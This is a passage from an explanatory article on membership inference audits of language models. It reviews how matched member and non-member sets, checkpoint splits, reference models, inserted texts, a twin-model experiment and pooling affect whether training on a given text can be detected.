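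They also applied the weights to Pythia-12b, using six parts of MIMIR. The apparent success of the loss-based test largely disappeared on arXiv papers, GitHub code and biomedical papers, where the members and non-members differed most. The correction was modest for Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages. These results fit other evidence that Pythia memorised little of its training data, but the researchers had no like-for-like result against which to check the corrected figures.

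In a simulation, the true AUC was 0.561, and the distribution shift raised the uncorrected figure to 0.669. The correction brought it down to 0.562 with the true propensity scores, but only to 0.595 with estimated scores, which left about a third of the error. The estimates came from logistic regression, which was the right kind of classifier for this simulated data, but nobody knows which kind is right for real text.

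An error of 0.034 may be acceptable for a model that has memorised a lot, but it is about twice the signal that Duan and colleagues found for Pythia's loss on Wikipedia. On text, these corrections have worked most clearly for small fine-tuned models, and the WikiText model was trained on the same passages dozens of times. These results are therefore little help in judging whether a correction could be precise enough for a large model trained on most texts only once or a few times.

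Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics. It measures how much the model's predictions of a text improve after it trains on that text, then subtracts the improvement over the same period on texts it has not yet trained on. A text that was always easier to predict does not distort the result, because the method compares only changes. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia and found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The method requires copies of the model saved during training, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

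### Unmeasured differences and wrong labels

No correction can remove a difference that the propensity classifier cannot detect. Suppose a developer collects only forum posts with many votes. People often quote popular posts on other websites, so the model may predict them well even if it never trained on the originals. If popularity can't be predicted from the text of a post, the classifier gives every post a score of about 0.5 and the correction changes nothing. The auditor would mistake the effect of popularity for the effect of training. Adding the number of votes as a feature would help, but only if the auditor has the vote counts and realises that they matter. Natural identifiers avoid this problem because the rule that generated them is known.

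Cebere and colleagues recommend that auditors publish their propensity models and audit texts so that others can try to build a better classifier. If someone finds a difference larger than the published scores allow for, the correction was too small, but the scores may still be wrong even if nobody finds one. The researchers also recommend reporting results from several kinds of classifier, but all of them can miss the same difference.

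The corrections also depend on the membership labels being correct. If 100 of 500 supposed members were never in the training data, the propensity scores will not identify them, and the audit will usually underestimate the leak.

In a copyright dispute, the two sides disagree about whether the suspect texts are members. An auditor could still label them as members and apply the pointwise correction. If the model had trained on none of the texts in the audit, its outputs could not improve on guesses based on the propensity scores, so a corrected bound above zero would be evidence of training. However, the auditor would have no known members or matching non-members to check those scores against, and a small error in the scores could also push the bound above zero.

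## What do audits find when members and non-members are comparable by design?

Some developers of open models publish the full training data, the order in which the model trained on it, and copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can often use these to choose members and non-members that differ only by chance, or very nearly so, instead of correcting for differences afterward.

When members and non-members are comparable by design, membership tests usually do little better than guessing on a document that the model trained on once. They do much better if the model trained on many copies of it, or if the auditor pools many documents.

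### Random splits of the Pile

The simplest design uses a random split made before training, such as the Pile's. For MIMIR, Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They ran five membership tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using passages of up to 200 words.

These results from 2024 were close to chance. On passages from the whole Pile, the loss had an AUC of 0.513 for the largest model, and the reference-model score, the best of the five tests, had an AUC of 0.558. On six of the seven kinds of text tested separately, no test reached 0.6 on any model. On the seventh, GitHub code, the highest AUC was 0.717.

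The GitHub result may not come from memorisation. Duan and colleagues had removed test passages that overlapped too much with the training data, and such a filter can make members and non-members differ. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) describes no such filter in its test of GitHub code from the Pile's own split, and reports an AUC of 0.494 for passages on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

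To find out why the tests did so badly, Duan and colleagues tested copies of Pythia saved at different points in training, each time using members from the most recent 100 steps. The AUC rose quickly early in training, then gradually fell as the model trained on more text. They suggest that a model overfits when it has trained on little data for its size and generalises better later. They also found that the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes a model made over the same data. Developers of large models usually make only about one pass, which makes members hard to detect.

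### Text the model has not reached yet

Even a random split can leave slight differences between the training and test parts if the developer removes duplicates afterwards. *CheckMIABench* gives the example of a rare document with two copies in the collection. If both copies land in the training part, deduplication leaves one, but if both land in the test part, and the researchers check that part for duplicates only against the training data, both remain. To prevent this, the developer has to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it, which is impossible after training.

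Auditors can get comparable members and non-members by using a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The members are text the model has already trained on at that point, and the non-members are text it has yet to train on. The two sets are comparable because developers shuffle the training data before training starts.

*CheckMIABench* applies this design to five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It uses a checkpoint from near the end of the first pass through the data and takes non-members from the next 1,500 training steps. The blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505, so the sets were well matched. The six membership tests had similar AUCs, from 0.487 to 0.513. On OLMo 7B, an earlier model than OLMo 2, the best test reached an AUC of 0.521. None of these results was significantly above chance.

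This does not contradict the slightly higher figures from MIMIR. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the AUC had a standard error of about 0.013, so the benchmark would usually fail to detect a true AUC of 0.516, the value Duan and colleagues found for the loss on Wikipedia.

Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, also used OLMo checkpoints, but deliberately varied how similar the members and non-members were. For their benchmark, OLMoMIA, they grouped texts by meaning, then built some versions from groups with very similar content and others from groups with very different content. They tested their own method, EM-MIA, which extends ReCaLL by working out which audited texts are most useful to place in front of the others.

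On passages of 64 tokens, EM-MIA had an AUC of 0.514 for random members and non-members, 0.472 for the most similar groups and 0.998 for the most different groups. The models and training steps were the same each time, so memorisation can't explain the increase. EM-MIA had probably learned to separate two topics. In one run on WikiMIA, its AUC fell towards 0, which supports this explanation because it means that the method separated the two sets almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round.

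OLMoMIA may also contain mislabelled texts. Its non-members come from training steps 400,000 to 500,000, but OLMo finished its first pass through the data at about step 452,000 and then trained on some of the same text again. If Kim and colleagues sampled evenly across this range, nearly half of their non-members came from the second pass, and the model may already have trained on them in the first. *CheckMIABench* stops at step 452,000 for this reason.

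### Matching on quality, date and vocabulary

A checkpoint split gives one result for a random mixture of text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues built matched sets for nine parts of OLMo 2's training data to get separate results for different kinds of text, including text from the later stages of training.

OLMo 2's developers had kept only material above a quality threshold for three of these parts, including Stack Exchange, and Shi and colleagues took texts from either side of it. For web pages, the threshold was a score of 0.01811 from an automatic quality rater, and the non-members just below it averaged 0.01809. This is the same idea as comparing papers from either side of a training cutoff, with quality in place of time. For the other six parts, Shi and colleagues used text that the developers had held out or left out at random.

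Candidate non-members that overlapped too much with the training data were discarded, and a program then searched for members to match the rest. It started with one selection of members and kept swapping texts in and out to bring their word frequencies, and their dates where known, closer to those of the non-members. The two sets had to contain the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. A blind classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50 at telling the two sets apart.

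Shi and colleagues ran 18 membership tests on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simple zlib score and a method trained on labelled members and non-members tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. The trained method fell to 0.61 when it was trained on different kinds of text from the kind it was tested on.

The average of 0.68 depends heavily on mathematics, and falls to 0.59 without three collections of mathematics problems. Among the tests that did best overall, the average AUC was 0.88 on the school problems of GSM8K and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions, but 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the higher scores on mathematics, because each web page occurred about nine times in the training data and each worked solution little more than once. However, such counts can miss reworded versions of the same problem.

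When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, the AUC changed by up to 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. On web pages about mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for the loss and fell by 0.31 for the zlib score. A mismatch between members and non-members can therefore make a test look better or worse than it is.

### Many reference models

An AUC near 0.5 could mean that training left almost no trace, or that the test was too weak to detect one. Hayes and colleagues addressed this with LiRA, a much stronger test that needs many reference models. They used 128 for each audit. For each text, LiRA compares the audited model's loss with the losses of reference models that trained on the text and others that did not. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed collection of web text.

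Among models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, had an AUC of only 0.553. The larger models were also trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of text, larger models were easier to audit.

A second pass clearly raised the AUC. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the full data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

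In an audit of a model with 140 million parameters, even the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most member-like included 287 non-members. Many members had only about an even chance of being identified, and the result could change with the random order of the training data, so better scores can solve only part of the problem.

### Texts inserted at random

Researchers can also add ordinary prose to the training data themselves, much as others add canaries. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a family of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters for this purpose. They collected book passages, biographies and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. The texts that appear 0 times are the non-members. The researchers also searched the rest of the training data for documents that already contained these texts and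 removed them.

The effect of repetition is very large. These are the AUCs of the plain loss for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Memorisation also depends on when a text appears in training. In separate runs with the smaller model, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one quarter of training. The final model showed no memorisation of texts inserted in the first quarter, but stronger memorisation than usual of texts inserted in the last. An audit of a finished model could therefore miss text that appeared only early in training.

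### A twin model

The ideal comparison is with a second model trained identically except for the texts in question. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this for thousands of documents at once. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the data, the starting point and the exact data order for the model's mid-training on 50 billion tokens.

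The experiment worked as follows:

1. Collect documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. For those meant to be new to the model, discard any that share a run of 40 or more words with its training data.
2. Form 7,814 pairs of documents from the same source, with similar lengths and similar losses before mid-training.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
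4. Repeat the institute's mid-training run with the same data in the same order, but replace 0.135% of the text with the inserted documents.
5. Use the institute's own finished model as the twin, since it trained on everything except the insertions.

The researchers then measured how much better the new model predicted each document than the twin did:

gain(d) = L(d) under the new model − L(d) under the twin,

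where L(d) is the average log-probability per token, or the loss with its sign reversed. They estimated the effect of training from all N pairs:

effect = (1/N) × the sum of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)].

Subtracting the partner's gain removes any improvement that the two documents share. The coin toss ensures that, on average, nothing else separates them.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. The effect was 0.022 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means that training on a document once raised the probability of a typical token in it by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, which chance could not plausibly produce across so many pairs.

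The same effect is too small to identify single documents. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but the TPR was only 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.031, which is larger than the effect. If 5% of the documents an auditor screens are members, only about 17% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be members.

No outside auditor would have the twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried references that are easier to get:

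| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe, data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

A model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good a reference as the twin. The checkpoint from before mid-training was much worse. Without a reference, the best score tested reached an AUC of only 0.566.

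The last column of the table concerns a collection rather than a single document. It gives the number of pairs that a t-test needs for 80% power, meaning that it detects real training 80% of the time, at an FPR of 5%. The number follows from the size of the effect relative to its variation, here 0.0221 / 0.0309, or about 0.71:

pairs needed ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3,

which rounds up to 13. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. By the same formula, an auditor who wanted an FPR of 1% would need about 20 pairs.

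Repetition made members easier to detect here too. For arXiv papers, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. The TPR at an FPR of 1% was 6% for one copy, 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

### Why papers outside the training data also gained

The new model also better predicted many documents that neither it nor the twin had trained on. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 nats per token on average, more than the 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained, relative to its partner, from being in the training data. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 and Stack Exchange posts 0.007.

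The likely reason is that about 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv. Training on thousands of papers makes a model better at predicting papers in general, because they share vocabulary, formatting and styles of argument. Random differences between training runs are too small to explain the gain. When Banaei and colleagues compared two of the institute's runs that differed only in data order, the average difference was 0.0001. But the amount of inserted text does not explain everything, because the smaller sources did not rank in order of how much text was inserted from each.

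An auditor who takes non-members from a different source than the suspect texts can therefore get a false positive. Banaei and colleagues compared the gains of 13 arXiv papers with those of Stack Exchange posts. They had never inserted any of these texts, but the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. The average gap between the two sources is about 0.042 − 0.007 = 0.035, which is larger than the real effect of training on a paper.

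The same could happen in a dispute over novels. If a developer trained a model on thousands of crime novels but not on the claimant's, the model could still have improved more on the claimant's books than on other kinds of text. An auditor could detect this only by comparing the claimant's books with other crime novels from outside the training data.

A related problem is that using a single threshold for all sources lowers the true positive rate (TPR). Held-out arXiv papers had the highest gains, so they determined the threshold for the other sources too. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the overall TPR rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. The TPR was 52% for Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers.

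Document format also affects audit results. For 278 pairs of papers, the researchers inserted the LaTeX source of one paper into the training data and held out text extracted from the PDF of the other. The twin's scores alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, although it had trained on neither. This difference disappeared when the researchers scored both papers in the same format. The effect of training on the LaTeX source was also only about a third as large when they measured it on the PDF text. An auditor whose copy of a document is in a different format from the developer's could therefore miss most of the evidence.

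### Pooling over longer texts and collections

Puerto and colleagues measured how much pooling helps, using the Pile's random split and a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters. They combined ten membership scores for each passage, then pooled the passages of a document or of 500 documents. These are the AUCs:

| Amount of text | arXiv | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
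| Passage of up to 2,048 tokens | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

ArXiv papers gave the best results partly because each is around 15,000 tokens long and so supplies several passages. Pooling helped much less where the passages contained almost no signal. For 500 documents, the AUC was 0.55 for US court opinions and for general web pages, and 0.497 for GitHub code. Puerto and colleagues concluded that the AUC for passages must exceed about 0.51 for pooling to be worthwhile.

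The figures for collections are less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, so the 1,000 collections the researchers drew overlap. If the available members are by chance slightly easier to predict than the available non-members, that difference recurs in nearly every collection. The Hacker News result had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs, which suggests that such differences affected the results. The method also used 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine the scores, and an auditor of a commercial model would rarely have these.

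The signal was much stronger after fine-tuning. Puerto and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Pythia model for four passes over held-out Wikipedia text, and the AUC for collections of 500 documents rose to 0.997.

### From small open models to large closed ones

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the most tightly controlled experiment used a single model with 1 billion. Large commercial models differ from these models in several ways that affect how much an audit can find.

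Larger models tend to memorise more from the same data. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one. In *OLMo-Detect*, the average AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Developers also train larger models on more text, which reduces memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, the model trained on the larger set memorised them less. Their largest set is only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Nobody can work out the net effect for a model whose size and training data are secret.

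Some of the findings have held for other open models. Shi and colleagues repeated part of their work on OLMo 3 and found the GSM8K problems at least as easy to detect as before. On web text, three models outside the OLMo family gave AUCs within 0.04 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size.

Post-training, which turns a raw model into a chatbot, does not remove the evidence either, at least in the one case where researchers measured this directly. After Banaei and colleagues put their model and its twin through the institute's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

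They caution that they inserted the documents during mid-training, near the end of the whole training process. Even within that stage, documents from the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their highest measured effect. These early documents ended up about as detectable as later ones only because the model learned more from each document early in the stage. A text that a commercial model trained on once, trillions of tokens before the end of training, would probably be harder to detect than these results suggest.

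The auditor's access makes the largest difference. As Kim and colleagues note, many commercial models return only generated text, which rules out nearly all of these tests. An outside auditor also has no twin, no copy of the developer's data and usually no earlier checkpoint. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, using the earlier checkpoint as the reference instead of the twin raised the number of pairs needed from 13 to 87, and the auditor of a closed model would normally have to use an even worse reference.
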